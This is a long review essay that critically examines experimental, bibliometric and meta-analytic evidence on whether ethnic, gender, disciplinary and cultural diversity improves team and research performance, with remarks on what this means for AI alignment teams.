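*Ethnic Diversity and Team Performance* (Hoogendoorn and van Praag, 2012) studied ethnicity in the same students and companies, so its results are not independent of those on gender. It counted students as non-Dutch if at least one parent was born outside the Netherlands. This applied to 55% of the students, who had roots in 53 countries, and their share of each team ranged from 20% to 90%. Most non-Dutch students had no teammate with roots in the same country, so teams with more non-Dutch students were more ethnically varied.

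Companies' results stayed flat or got slightly worse as the non-Dutch share of the team rose to about 55%, then improved as it rose further. Hoogendoorn and van Praag suggest that members of the most mixed teams learned more from each other. These teams started with more varied knowledge of subjects such as entrepreneurship and leadership, and their members reported learning more during the year. They also reported slightly more personal conflict, but their teams still sold more.

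If alignment teams followed this pattern, adding one researcher from another culture to a team of twelve would have no measurable effect, and the benefit would begin only when such researchers were in the majority. But the evidence for a turning point is weak. Hoogendoorn and van Praag found no significant effect when they tested for a steady rise or fall. They then chose the 55% cutoff from the same data they used to test for an increase above it, which makes such an increase easier to find. The students also rated their own knowledge, so some of the apparent learning may have been increased confidence.

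### When mixed teams did worse

In two other experiments, diversity among teammates made performance worse. Elizabeth Lyons (2017), in *Team Production in International Labor Markets*, hired programmers through an online platform and had some work alone and others in teams. Teamwork improved results when teammates came from the same country but worsened them when teammates came from different countries. Lyons's explanation is that teammates from different countries had more trouble communicating.

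This result is relevant to AI companies, whose software engineers do similar work. But Lyons's programmers were strangers hired for a single job, whereas colleagues at a company can get used to each other's English and ways of working. A company that brings in people from abroad for a week-long project might see a similar result, but permanent hires would have more time to overcome the difficulty.

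In *Diversity and Team Performance in a Kenyan Organization*, Marx, Pons and Suri (2021) studied door-to door canvassers for a non-profit organization, who were randomly assigned teammates, supervisors and lists of people to visit. Ethnic differences between teammates reduced performance, but differences between a team and its supervisor often improved it. The researchers looked for reasons in data on how the canvassers spent their time. Teammates from the same ethnic group seemed to organize their work more efficiently, while teams from the same group as their supervisor seemed to make less effort.

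A study that only counted the ethnic groups in each unit might have missed both effects, because they could cancel out. The results also suggest that an AI company could benefit when the person who checks a team's work has a different background from the team, even if differences within the team slow it down. For example, engineers might document a safety test more carefully for a reviewer from outside their group. But Marx and colleagues' explanation may depend on relations between ethnic groups in Kenya, and disciplines do not have the same history of political rivalry.

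### One question, more than seventy teams

The student companies and canvassers had results that anyone could count, but research teams often have no known answer to check their conclusions against. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke, Alexander Wuttke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of social scientists the same survey data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams found that it does, some found the opposite, and many found no clear effect.

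Each team had to make many decisions that reasonable researchers could make differently, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration. Breznau and colleagues recorded these decisions, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. They also reported that the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted the teams' results.

George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the experiment in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2024) and reached a different conclusion about beliefs. Before seeing the data, the participating researchers had said whether immigration laws should be stricter or more relaxed. Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate more positive effects on support for social programmes, while teams that opposed it tended to estimate more negative ones. The researchers had also rated each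 other's methods, and they gave lower ratings to teams with strong views in either direction.

The two conclusions can both be true. A factor correlated at 0.2 with the results accounts for only 4% of their variance, so beliefs could shift estimates in a consistent direction and still explain very little of why any two teams disagree. In a single paper, the researchers' beliefs may matter less than the many small decisions they made. But if almost everyone in a field has similar beliefs, even a small effect can shift the field's average estimate, and publishing more papers will not correct it.

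Borjas and Breznau therefore provide evidence that a team's composition can affect its findings, but not that mixed teams are more accurate. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration in these data. A team with one member from each side might produce an estimate near the middle, but the true effect could be at either end of the range. If the effect were strongly negative, the teams opposed to immigration would be the most accurate.

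Nobody randomly assigned the researchers' views or their teammates either. People who favour immigration may differ from those who oppose it in training or country, which could affect their methods. The low ratings for teams with strong views don't show whether disagreement within a team helps, because a team whose average view is moderate may consist of two moderates rather than two people who disagree. To test this, researchers would have to assign people with known views to like-minded or mixed pairs and give them data with a known answer, such as simulated data.

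Alignment researchers face many similar choices. To estimate how often a chatbot deceives its users, a team has to decide what counts as deception, which prompts to use and how to treat ambiguous answers. Researchers who expect deception may write prompts that are more likely to produce it, while those who doubt the risk may stop looking sooner. If teams with opposing expectations analysed the same chatbot, comparing their estimates would at least show how much the results depend on such choices.

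### What separates the successes from the failures

The mixed averages in Cowgill and colleagues' study benefited from different errors without anyone having to communicate. The students had to communicate but had a year to get used to each other. Lyons's programmers had to work together with little chance to get used to each other, and did worse when they came from different countries. This pattern fits the idea that diversity hurts teams early and helps them later. But the experiments also differed in country, task, pay and kind of diversity, so the comparison cannot show that time made the difference. An experimenter could test this more directly by giving some mixed teams a week and others six months to do similar work.

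The kind of task probably also matters. Canvassers follow a routine, so a teammate's different background gives them few new ideas, while any difficulty in coordinating means fewer visits. The students, however, had to decide what to sell and to whom. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that diversity helps most with complex or uncertain work, which would explain this difference. It explains Lyons's result less easily, since programming is hardly routine, although a clear specification leaves programmers with fewer decisions to discuss.

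Alignment research is more like starting a company than canvassing, because projects can last for months and a team may spend weeks deciding what to study before running any tests. This gives people with different backgrounds more chances to contribute, but also to misunderstand each other. A philosopher and an engineer may finish a project still disagreeing about whether they have measured honesty, whereas a programmer and a customer can agree that a website works.

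None of these experimenters assigned people to teams by discipline, so their results apply to interdisciplinary teams only by analogy. A Dutch student and a Turkish student on the same business course share far more vocabulary than an engineer and an anthropologist do. An interdisciplinary team could therefore have both a larger early disadvantage and a larger later benefit.

Laboratories can avoid some of the drawbacks by having people work separately before they meet. Working separately keeps their errors independent, as in Cowgill and colleagues' study, and meeting afterward lets them discuss the reasons for a judgment that only one of them made.

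Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers' personal characteristics did not predict how biased their programs were, while Borjas and Breznau found that immigration researchers' political views did predict their estimates. Perhaps politics affects research more than gender or implicit associations do. Another possible explanation is that the engineers knew someone would score their predictions against real test results, and earned grades or money for accuracy, whereas the researchers had no correct answer to aim for. If the second explanation is right, who does the research matters most on questions whose answers no one can check, and alignment has many of those.

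## What publication records show about diverse science teams

The experiments on mixed teams mostly involved students, programmers and canvassers. Publication records cover real research and list who wrote each of millions of papers. They also include interdisciplinary teams, which none of the experiments set out to create. However, scientists choose their own co-authors, so the teams are not random.

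In most of these studies, researchers take a large database of papers and infer each author's ethnicity or gender from their name, their location from their affiliation, and their expertise from their earlier papers. They combine these guesses into a diversity score for each paper. Then they check whether papers with higher scores have more citations or look more original, adjusting for factors such as publication year and the number of authors.

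One common score is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of authors in group i. A paper by one Japanese and two British authors scores 1 − (1/9 + 4/9) = 0.44. The score is 0 if all three belong to the same group and 0.67 if they belong to three different groups. Unlike the Rao-Stirling index, it does not depend on how different the groups are.

### Ethnic diversity across fields and within them

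The best-known study of this kind is *Ethnic Diversity Increases Scientific Impact*, a 2018 preprint by AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon, published in a journal as *The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration*. They analysed 1,045,401 papers from 24 subfields, published up to 2009. Each paper had at least two authors, most of whom worked in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia.

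AlShebli and colleagues compared five kinds of diversity: ethnicity, discipline, gender, affiliation and academic age (the time since a scientist's first paper). For each kind, they calculated a group score for each paper's coauthors and an individual score for everyone a scientist had ever written with. They measured impact by the number of citations a paper received in its first five years.

Ethnic diversity had the strongest relationship with impact. Across the 24 subfields, the correlation between average ethnic diversity and average citations was 0.77 for group diversity and 0.55 for individual diversity.

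These correlations compare fields, so they don't show that any team gained from being diverse. Suppose that papers in nanotechnology average 20 citations and papers in philosophy average 3. If nanotechnology laboratories also recruit more people from abroad, diversity and citations will correlate across the two fields, even if diverse teams are cited no more than uniform ones within either field.

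The correlations within each subfield, given in the study's supplement, are far smaller. Those for group ethnic diversity range from 0.00 to 0.20, with a median of 0.05. A correlation of 0.05 accounts for only 0.25% of the variance in citations between papers, whereas 0.77 accounts for 59% of the variance between fields. Ethnic diversity's lead over the other kinds of diversity is also much smaller within subfields, where the median correlation is 0.04 for academic age and between 0.03 and 0.04 for discipline. Yet AlShebli and colleagues conclude that recruiters should always promote ethnic diversity, while multidisciplinarity should not be an end in itself.

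The researchers tried to isolate the effect of ethnicity by randomly shuffling the scientists' ethnicities and leaving everything else about the papers unchanged. In the shuffled data, the correlations across fields fell to about 0.04. This shows that the original pattern was not a coincidence, but not what caused it. Shuffling would also remove a correlation that arose because rich fields attract both citations and foreign researchers. And because each paper's citation count stayed the same, the test can't show how many citations a team would have received with different members.

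### What matching leaves out

AlShebli and colleagues also used coarsened exact matching, a method that sorts papers into broad categories and compares only papers in the same categories. They matched diverse papers with less diverse ones by year, number of authors, field, the ranking of the authors' universities and the authors' earlier impact. They matched scientists by academic age, number of collaborators, discipline and university ranking. The gains in citations were largest when they compared the extremes:

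| Most diverse compared with least diverse | Gain for papers | Gain for scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% and bottom 10% | 11.6% | 55.5% |
| Top 20% and bottom 20% | 13.0% | 43.3% |
| Top 30% and bottom 30% | 7.4% | 30.5% |
| Top 40% and bottom 40% | 7.4% | 26.8% |
| Top half and bottom half | 5.0% | 18.6% |

This is better evidence than the correlation across fields, but the categories are very broad. Universities are either in the world's top 500 or not, so a paper from Harvard can be matched with one from a university ranked 499th. The authors' earlier impact is either in the top quarter or not.

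The matching groups 24 subfields into eight fields, so a cardiology paper can apparently be matched with a nursing paper. If cardiology has both more diverse teams and more citations, some of the citation difference between cardiology and nursing will look like a benefit of diversity in the matched results.

The 55.5% gain for scientists deserves even less weight, because that comparison did not match scientists by their earlier impact. Success could cause the diversity, since a scientist who becomes famous will get more invitations from abroad and build up a more varied list of co-authors. The comparison also included matches for only 31,500 of the 139,822 most diverse scientists, less than a quarter.

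*Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* (2025) examines similar kinds of diversity in biomedical papers. It finds that the relationship between diversity and impact depends on other factors, such as the number of authors, and warns that analyses without proper controls can inflate or distort diversity's apparent effect.

### Names and cultural traditions

The ethnicity data come from software that sorts names into 13 groups with 80% accuracy. If its errors are independent, the software labels all three members of a three-person team correctly only 51% of the time, so many teams it labels as mixed may be uniform. Random errors usually weaken a correlation, so the true relationship could be stronger than the published one. But the errors may not be random, since some groups have more distinctive names than others.

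Even perfect labels would not measure cultural traditions. The 13 groups include French, Italian, Germanic and Nordic, but only one for the Indian subcontinent and one called "Africans", so a Tamil and a Punjabi may fall in the same group. A Black American called James Williams would probably count as British, and a fourth-generation Japanese American who speaks only English might count as Japanese.

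In the four countries in the data, unusual names also partly indicate immigration. Scientists who move abroad for a job have often beaten applicants from many countries, so they may be unusually able. A team that includes them could write better papers because of their ability, and a matching method that divides authors into only two levels of past success would miss much of this difference in ability.

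### Expertise diversity and late citations

Zheng and colleagues based their scores on authors' earlier papers, so they did not have to guess at backgrounds. The distance between two people is 0 if they have the same mix of fields and √2 (about 1.41) if their fields are completely unrelated.

The researchers started with 22.8 million papers and 4.4 million patents from 1950 to 2019. They could score the 11.0 million papers that had at least two authors with five or more published papers each. Within each team size, they ranked teams by their average distance and divided them into five equal groups.

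After two years, teams with more varied expertise had no significant advantage in citations. After five years, they had a moderate advantage among larger teams, and after ten years the gap was substantial. Among teams of five or more authors, papers by the most varied fifth averaged 31.0 citations, 40.9% more than the average of about 22 for the least varied fifth. For papers from the 1980s, the gap was even wider after 20 and 30 years.

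The extra citations came mainly from other fields. This wider readership is a benefit if those readers build on the work. Within the paper's own field, varied and specialist teams received about the same number of citations, even after ten years. Readers in that field know it best, so there is little sign here that varied teams do better work by its standards.

The long-term advantage was consistent in the natural sciences, but in engineering and mathematics it was not significant and sometimes reversed. Most technical alignment research is closer to engineering than to biology, so this exception matters more for alignment than the overall figure does.

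The citation gap was largest for teams that lacked other kinds of diversity. Among teams of five or more authors at one institution, those with the most varied expertise received 49.0% more citations than those with the least. For teams from a single country, the figure was 43.5%. International teams of two to four people showed no significant gain from more varied expertise, although international teams received more citations overall.

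It is less certain whether the advantage grows with team size. Zheng and colleagues found that it does, but *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* reports a weaker relationship between expertise diversity and impact in teams of six or more. The two studies measured expertise differently, and the second covers only biomedicine. Zheng and colleagues also describe their findings as correlational.

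### Is there a best gender mix?

Two newer studies examined whether more gender diversity is always better or only up to a point. They are not fully independent, because Chengzhi Zhang and Yi Zhao worked on both.

*The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 133,858 papers published from 2007 to 2015 by PLOS, an open-access publisher whose journals are mostly biomedical. The journals require a statement of what each author did. Authors who conceived, supervised or wrote the study counted as leaders, while those who collected data or ran experiments counted as support. The same person could be in both groups.

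*Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) treats each team as a whole. It covers 14,004 papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI research that deals with human language, and 14,113 papers from library and information science journals. Women held 22.2% of the author positions in the NLP papers.

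Both studies measured gender diversity with entropy, although Zhang and colleagues did so only as a check on their main results:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of women. H is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 if there are equal numbers of men and women. The researchers then fitted this curve, adjusting for other factors:

ln(citations + 1) = a + bH + cH²

If b is positive and c is negative, citations rise with diversity and then fall. The peak is where the slope, b + 2cH, equals zero, so H = −b/2c. For the NLP papers, b is 0.559 and c is −0.704, which puts the peak at 0.559/1.408, or about 0.40. The same calculation gives the other peaks, and the fitted curves also imply how a team at the peak, or one with equal numbers of men and women, would compare with a single-gender team:

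| Group | b | c | Peak entropy | Smaller gender's share at the peak | Citations at the peak | Citations with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOS leaders | 0.1746 | −0.1704 | 0.51 | 11% | +5% | 0% |
| PLOS support | 0.2287 | −0.1789 | 0.64 | 16% | +8% | +5% |
| NLP teams | 0.559 | −0.704 | 0.40 | 8% | +12% | −13% |
| Library science teams | 0.315 | −0.370 | 0.43 | 9% | +7% | −5% |

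Zhang and colleagues report a share of 6.9% at the NLP peak, but an entropy of 0.397 corresponds to about 7.9%. In their main analysis, they use the Gini impurity, which they call the "Blau index", and get 10.25%. They conclude that the most impactful teams have between 5% and 15% of one gender.

This is poor advice for most teams, because the less common gender can make up between 5% and 15% of a team only if there are at least seven authors. Most of the NLP papers with more than one author had two to four. A mixed pair always has an entropy of 1 and a mixed team of three always has 0.92, so teams this small cannot reach the range where the curve peaks. Compared with single-gender teams of the same size, the curve predicts 13% fewer citations for a mixed pair, 8% fewer for a mixed team of three, and 1% fewer for a team of four with one person of the other gender.

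The curve may also partly reflect team size. In teams with only one woman, the proportion of women falls as team size rises, and larger teams tend to get more citations. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for team size only by whether a team had at least six members. A ten-person team with one woman could therefore do better than a six-person team with one woman because four more people did the work and publicized it.

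Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the exact number of authors, so their result is less vulnerable to this problem. But a leadership group needs about nine people, one of a different gender from the rest, to reach their peak of 0.51, and about 65% of their teams had six or fewer authors in total.

Their results for roles are more informative. Teams with only women as leaders and only men in support had about 20% more citations than teams with men and women in both roles. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 7% to 34%), probably because such teams are rare. Among teams of up to six people, those with a more even gender mix among leaders tended to have fewer citations, while those with a more even mix in support tended to have more. In larger teams, the negative relationship for leaders disappeared.

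All of these effects are small compared with everything else that determines citations. Adding gender diversity to Zhao and colleagues' model increased the share of variation in citations it explained from 12.85% to 12.92%. In the NLP papers, the simple correlation between gender diversity and citations was −0.007.

Citations may also reflect how readers treat work by women. Zhang and colleagues review several studies in which papers led by women received fewer citations than papers led by men. Of the single-gender teams in their NLP data, 94% were all male, so the study mostly compared mixed teams with all-male ones. If some readers overlook work by women, a mixed team could write a better paper and still receive no more citations.

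The curve also does not appear in every field. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with that of Yang and colleagues, who studied 6.6 million medical papers and found that the advantage of mixed teams grew as the numbers of men and women became more equal. These findings therefore do not support treating 10%, or any other share, as a target for alignment teams.

### The costs of working together

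Citation studies measure what a collaboration produced but not the difficulties of working together. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied these difficulties in projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science* summarizes their study of 62 collaborations from 1998 and 1999. Projects whose lead investigators came from more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as those with fewer. Projects involving more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Bringing the researchers together in person reduced this disadvantage slightly.

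*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined a larger set of 491 collaborations and found that how people organized their work predicted what they achieved. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing on knowledge were especially important. The outcomes included new knowledge, new tools and trained students, so the study covers benefits that citations don't measure.

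Working across institutions may therefore be harder than working across disciplines. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that varied expertise had the strongest relationship with citations when everyone worked at the same institution. An AI laboratory that wants a philosopher's help may do better with one at its own institution than with one at another university. But making a team more culturally diverse often means working with people in other countries, who are usually at other institutions too. If such a project goes badly, an observer could easily blame a clash of cultures for problems caused by an eight-hour time difference.

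The projects with more disciplines did no better than those with fewer, so the summary does not suggest that adding disciplines improved outcomes. The investigators were also reporting on their own success.

Interdisciplinary work may also have drawbacks for individual scientists. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) conclude that interdisciplinary scientists are cited more but publish less. A study that compares citations per paper can detect the prominence but not the lower productivity. For example, a scientist who writes eight papers with 25 citations each looks more successful per paper than one who writes ten papers with 20 each, although both have 200 citations. A young researcher who needs a certain number of papers to get a permanent job may be right to worry about publishing two fewer.

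### Larger audiences and missing failures

If a paper by a mixed team gets more citations, the team may have had better ideas, or it may have known more people. Three authors trained in Nanjing, Delhi and Toronto may have former colleagues in all three cities who hear about their paper, while three authors trained in Toronto know many of the same people. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* (2026) calls the effect of better ideas a cognitive boost and the effect of wider contacts a social boost, and says that researchers still debate why international papers have more citations. It also criticizes most large studies for treating the country of an author's institution as a measure of how the author thinks. Such a study would count a Brazilian who did her doctorate in Boston and still works there as American.

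Zheng and colleagues found that the advantage of varied teams remained when they excluded self-citations, so self-citation alone cannot explain it. But former students and colleagues can still cite a paper because they know its authors. A stricter test would count only citations from people with no recent connection to any of the authors.

Failed collaborations are a more serious problem, because a team that breaks up before publishing leaves no record in these databases. Suppose that mixed teams abandon half their projects and uniform teams abandon a quarter. If the mixed teams' published papers average 24 citations and the uniform teams' average 20, a citation study will show a 20% advantage for mixed teams. But the mixed teams averaged 12 citations per project started, while the uniform teams averaged 15.

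Publication records miss teams that break up before publishing anything. An engineer and an anthropologist might spend six months studying how people confide in chatbots, fail to agree on what would count as evidence, and return to their own work on good terms. To include such cases, researchers would have to start from a list of funded projects, as Cummings and Kiesler did, or follow teams from their first meeting.

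### From science in general to AI safety and ethics

Of these studies, the one on NLP papers is closest to alignment and AI ethics research, but it measures only gender. A study of disciplines could start with Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers and compare the later influence of papers by mixed and specialist teams.

Such a study would have to change some of the usual methods. Zheng and colleagues scored only authors with at least five earlier papers, which would exclude many people in a field this young. Zhao and colleagues excluded authors with one of the 60 most common Chinese and Korean surnames because gender-prediction software is inaccurate for those names. Doing the same in AI research would remove a large share of the authors, including many whose cultural background the study is meant to examine.

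The papers Roytburg and Miller analyzed date from 2020 to 2025, so researchers cannot count ten years of citations for all of them until 2035. Until then, they could check whether other teams have reproduced the papers' results or used their methods.

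## Pooled results from many team studies

Studies of mixed teams disagree partly because many of them are small. Even if diversity had no effect, a study of 50 teams would find a correlation stronger than 0.1, positive or negative, about half the time. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones, so chance errors largely cancel out. But averaging cannot remove an error that the studies share. For example, if members of mixed teams everywhere underrate their own work, averaging a hundred studies that rely on self-ratings will still make diversity look worse than it is.

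Researchers who do a meta-analysis must also choose which studies to include and which subgroups to compare, and they could make these choices after seeing which ones give an interesting result. A registered report limits this freedom. The researchers send their questions and methods to a journal before they collect any data, and reviewers criticize the plan. If the journal accepts the plan, it agrees to publish the results whatever they are.

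Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, used this procedure in a meta-analysis far larger than any earlier one they list. They searched in 13 languages, screened about 50,000 sources and kept 615 reports, which contained 2,638 correlations between a type of diversity and a measure of team performance. They excluded student teams unless the students did real organizational work, such as running a start-up.

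They divided diversity into three kinds: demographic, cognitive and job-related. Their cognitive category covers level of education, field of degree, personality, values and intelligence. Their job-related category covers tenure (how long people have been in their jobs) and function (the kind of work they do, such as marketing or engineering).

| Kind of diversity | Correlations pooled | Average correlation with performance | 95% confidence interval | 80% credibility interval |
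|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 2,638 | 0.024 | 0.015 to 0.033 | −0.167 to 0.215 |
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 | −0.150 to 0.233 |

All four averages are positive and statistically significant. They are also significantly below 0.1, which Wallrich and colleagues had chosen in advance as the smallest correlation that would matter in practice.

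### How small the average is

A correlation of 0.024 accounts for about 0.06% of the variance in performance, while a correlation at the threshold of 0.1 would account for 1%. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 50.8% of the time. At the threshold, it would perform better 53.2% of the time.

Wallrich and colleagues acknowledge that any such threshold is subjective. A company with thousands of teams might care about an average gain that a manager with one team would never notice. But the gain would have to be real, and the estimate for demographic diversity is especially fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when they removed 23 papers with apparent reporting errors. They also estimate that only about a third of the expected significant negative correlations for demographic diversity were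 published, although this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 13% to 73%). The true average could therefore be zero or slightly negative.

Papers that set out to test the effect of diversity reported stronger correlations than papers that included it only as a background variable. Someone who reads only studies about diversity will therefore overestimate its effects.

### The variation behind the average

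The confidence intervals in the table show how precisely the researchers know the average correlation, while the 80% credibility intervals show the range in which they expect 80% of the true correlations to fall. For all kinds of diversity together, the credibility interval runs from −0.167 to 0.215. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 44% of them are negative. About 30% are above 0.1 and about 20% are below −0.1, so roughly half would count as large enough to matter.

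Wallrich and colleagues attribute 91.7% of the variation in results to differences between individual effects within samples and only 1.7% to differences between samples, with chance accounting for the rest. A sample is one set of teams, such as fifty sales teams at a bank, and a study often reports several correlations for it. In those fifty teams, varied tenure might go with higher sales while varied ages go with lower customer satisfaction. Differences between workplaces therefore seem to explain little of the variation, and a laboratory that asks whether diversity helps its teams may need to specify which kind of diversity and which outcome it means.

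This also helps to explain why features of whole samples, such as the country or the task, accounted for so little of the variation in effects. None of the conditions that Wallrich and colleagues had planned to test accounted for as much as 5% of it.

### Conditions that made a difference

Some conditions did affect the correlations slightly. Cognitive and job-related diversity, but not demographic diversity, correlated more positively with performance when tasks were complex, meaning they required advanced education or expertise. The average correlation was 0.056 for outcomes involving creativity or innovation, compared with 0.020 for other outcomes.

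National culture also made some difference. The relationship between cognitive diversity and performance was less favourable in more collectivist countries, where people put more weight on the group than on the individual. For diversity in general, the relationship was more favourable in countries with low power distance, where people are less willing to accept large inequalities of authority. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that people with unusual views find it easier to speak up when authority is shared. They used national figures because few studies described how authority worked inside the teams, but a strict boss could easily undo the advantage of working in a low power distance country such as Denmark.

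The most relevant estimate for AI research is for research and development teams, where the average correlation between diversity and performance was 0.058 (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.083), compared with 0.020 for other teams. A correlation of 0.058 accounts for only about 0.3% of the variance in performance, and the more diverse of two teams would perform better 51.8% of the time. The comparison between team types was exploratory and not part of the registered plan. The higher correlation came mainly from job-related diversity and did not appear for cognitive diversity, which includes field of degree.

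Wallrich and colleagues predicted correlations above 0.1 both for complex tasks and for studies from the past decade, but neither prediction held. They found no sign that the relationship had become more positive over the years, even though prejudice against several groups has declined and many companies now have programmes for managing diversity.

How long a team had been together made no consistent difference either. This weakens the suggestion, based on comparing the student companies with Lyons's short-term programmers, that mixed teams start badly and improve as people get used to each other.

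The conditions that theorists emphasize most remain untested. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that mixed groups need a culture in which people feel free to speak. Wallrich and colleagues planned to examine this as psychological safety, but had to drop it from the analysis, along with attitudes to diversity and remote work, because too few studies reported it.

### Wider information and divided groups

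Psychologists expect diversity to affect a team in two opposite ways. It gives the team more information, as Fazelpour and Fleisher argue. But people also tend to sort their colleagues into "us" and "them", and to trust and favour their own group. This second idea comes from social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed in the 1970s. If both mechanisms operate, their effects could largely cancel out, leaving an average effect close to zero.

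The best-known attempt to measure them separately for culture is by Stahl, Maznevski and colleagues (2010), in *Unraveling the effects of cultural diversity in teams*. They pooled 108 studies of 10,632 teams and looked at what happened inside the teams as well as at how they performed:

| Outcome | Correlations pooled | Teams | Average correlation with cultural diversity | 95% confidence interval |
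|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 5 | 160 | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Satisfaction | 9 | 425 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Disagreement about the task | 11 | 629 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Effective communication | 8 | 300 | −0.03 | −0.15 to 0.09 |
| Cohesion and trust | 22 | 1,382 | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.02 |
| Performance | 42 | 7,184 | −0.02 | −0.04 to 0.00 |

Culturally mixed teams were more creative than uniform teams but disagreed more and were less cohesive, and their overall performance was about the same. Stahl and colleagues interpret this as gains and friction offsetting each other, but they did not test whether the extra creativity raised performance or the extra conflict lowered it. The finding on satisfaction surprised them because they had expected people to be happier among teammates like themselves.

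The result for creativity is the weakest part of the evidence, although it is the one advocates of mixed teams would most like to rely on. It comes from only five studies, whose results differed by more than chance would explain. Stahl and colleagues used a method that assumes all studies estimate the same underlying effect, which makes the confidence interval too narrow when they don't. Allowing for the differences would widen the interval to about −0.10 to 0.42 if the five studies were equally large. *Team creativity/innovation in culturally diverse teams* (2019), a later meta-analysis, notes that earlier reviews of this question had at most eight samples.

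Stahl and colleagues also found that cultural diversity was associated with more conflict in complex tasks (0.09) but not in simple ones (−0.10). Mixed teams may therefore have more to gain from complex work but also more to argue about. Conflict was also higher in mixed teams that had spent more time together, but the dividing line was only 20 hours, so we can infer little about a research team that works together for two years.

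They also found that cultural differences between people from one country had about the same relationship with conflict and cohesion as differences between people from several countries. Each group had only three to six studies, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference. But it gives some reason to think that an American laboratory could encounter both the benefits and the friction of cultural diversity without hiring anyone from abroad, for example by working with Navajo and Vietnamese American researchers.

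### Evidence for each mechanism

A more recent meta-analysis, *It's about the process, not the product* (Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, 2024), tested the two mechanisms for demographic diversity. It pooled 406 effects from 38,304 teams and started from the categorization-elaboration model, which combines the two mechanisms. Categorization means sorting colleagues into groups, and elaboration means exchanging information and thinking it through together.

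Demographically mixed teams did more categorization, as the model predicts, but Traylor and colleagues found no support for a link between demographic diversity and elaboration. This is hard to reconcile with Fazelpour and Fleisher's claim that people in mixed groups expect disagreement and therefore explain themselves more fully. If that happened in most workplaces, mixed teams should exchange more information on average. It could still happen in some kinds of work, or in experiments where researchers make sure each person knows something the others don't.

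Wallrich and colleagues found that the average relationship between demographic diversity and team performance was just above zero. From the earlier findings alone, one would expect demographically mixed teams to perform worse, since they have the friction without the extra exchange of information. One possible reason they don't is that members can belong to different groups without treating the difference as important.

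Research on "faultlines" supports this explanation. A faultline is a potential split in a team where several differences coincide. For instance, an alignment team might consist of three young male engineers in San Francisco and three older female philosophers in Oxford. The faultline is dormant if the members hardly think of themselves as two camps, and activated if they do. Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues pooled 168 studies of 24,953 teams and found that dormant faultlines were associated with more conflict but had no direct relationship with performance, and that the harm depended on whether the faultline was activated. A laboratory could presumably make this less likely by hiring one of the philosophers in San Francisco, or by giving an engineer and a philosopher joint responsibility for part of the project.

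Poor measurement is another possible reason for the mismatch. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (2025), a systematic review, finds that studies often cite the categorization-elaboration model but define and measure team processes in ways that do not fit it. The model concerns how categorization and elaboration affect each other, so a study needs to measure both to examine that relationship.

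Some kinds of diversity may bring more useful information to a team than others. Wallrich and colleagues found small positive correlations between team performance and diversity in degree, function and nationality, but no significant ones for ethnicity, age, level of education or values. They suggest that people with different degrees, jobs or nationalities have different bodies of knowledge, while ethnicity and age have more to do with identity. But they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they admit it does not easily account for the positive correlations they found for gender and tenure.

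### From companies to alignment teams

Most of these teams did work very different from alignment research. About 43% of the data in Wallrich and colleagues' meta-analysis concern top management teams, whose performance is often measured by the whole company's profits. Profits also depend on competitors, interest rates and the work of thousands of employees, so even an improvement in the executives' decisions might be hard to detect. The average correlation between diversity and company finances was 0.011, compared with 0.033 for other outcomes.

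There is especially little evidence on culture. Of the 2,638 correlations overall, only about 100 concern ethnicity, which is 9% of those for demographic diversity, and ethnicity is only a proxy for cultural tradition. Values are a closer proxy, but a questionnaire about values at a bank would not show what people from different traditions could contribute to alignment research.

Field of degree, the closest measure of discipline in the data, accounts for about 28% of the correlations for cognitive diversity (roughly 210). Their average correlation is positive but well under 0.1. However, the most common measure of diversity in the data is the Gini impurity, which could give a team of two mechanical and two electrical engineers the same score as a team of two engineers and two anthropologists. If large differences between disciplines bring much larger gains or losses than small ones, these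 studies would not distinguish them.

An average correlation also captures only a straight-line relationship. If performance rose as teams became moderately diverse and then fell as they became very diverse, the correlation could be zero even though diversity mattered a great deal. Of the 534 English-language reports, only 33 tested for a curve, and only one properly checked whether performance reversed direction instead of levelling off.

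Nearly all of the data are observational, so a benefit could also stay hidden if, for example, managers gave their most varied teams the hardest problems. Wallrich and colleagues reply that a strong effect should still produce a noticeable correlation. This seems generally right, because this kind of selection would have to cancel the benefit almost exactly, across many kinds of organization, to leave an average correlation of 0.024. The argument is much weaker for a single kind of team that makes up a small part of the data, such as interdisciplinary research groups.

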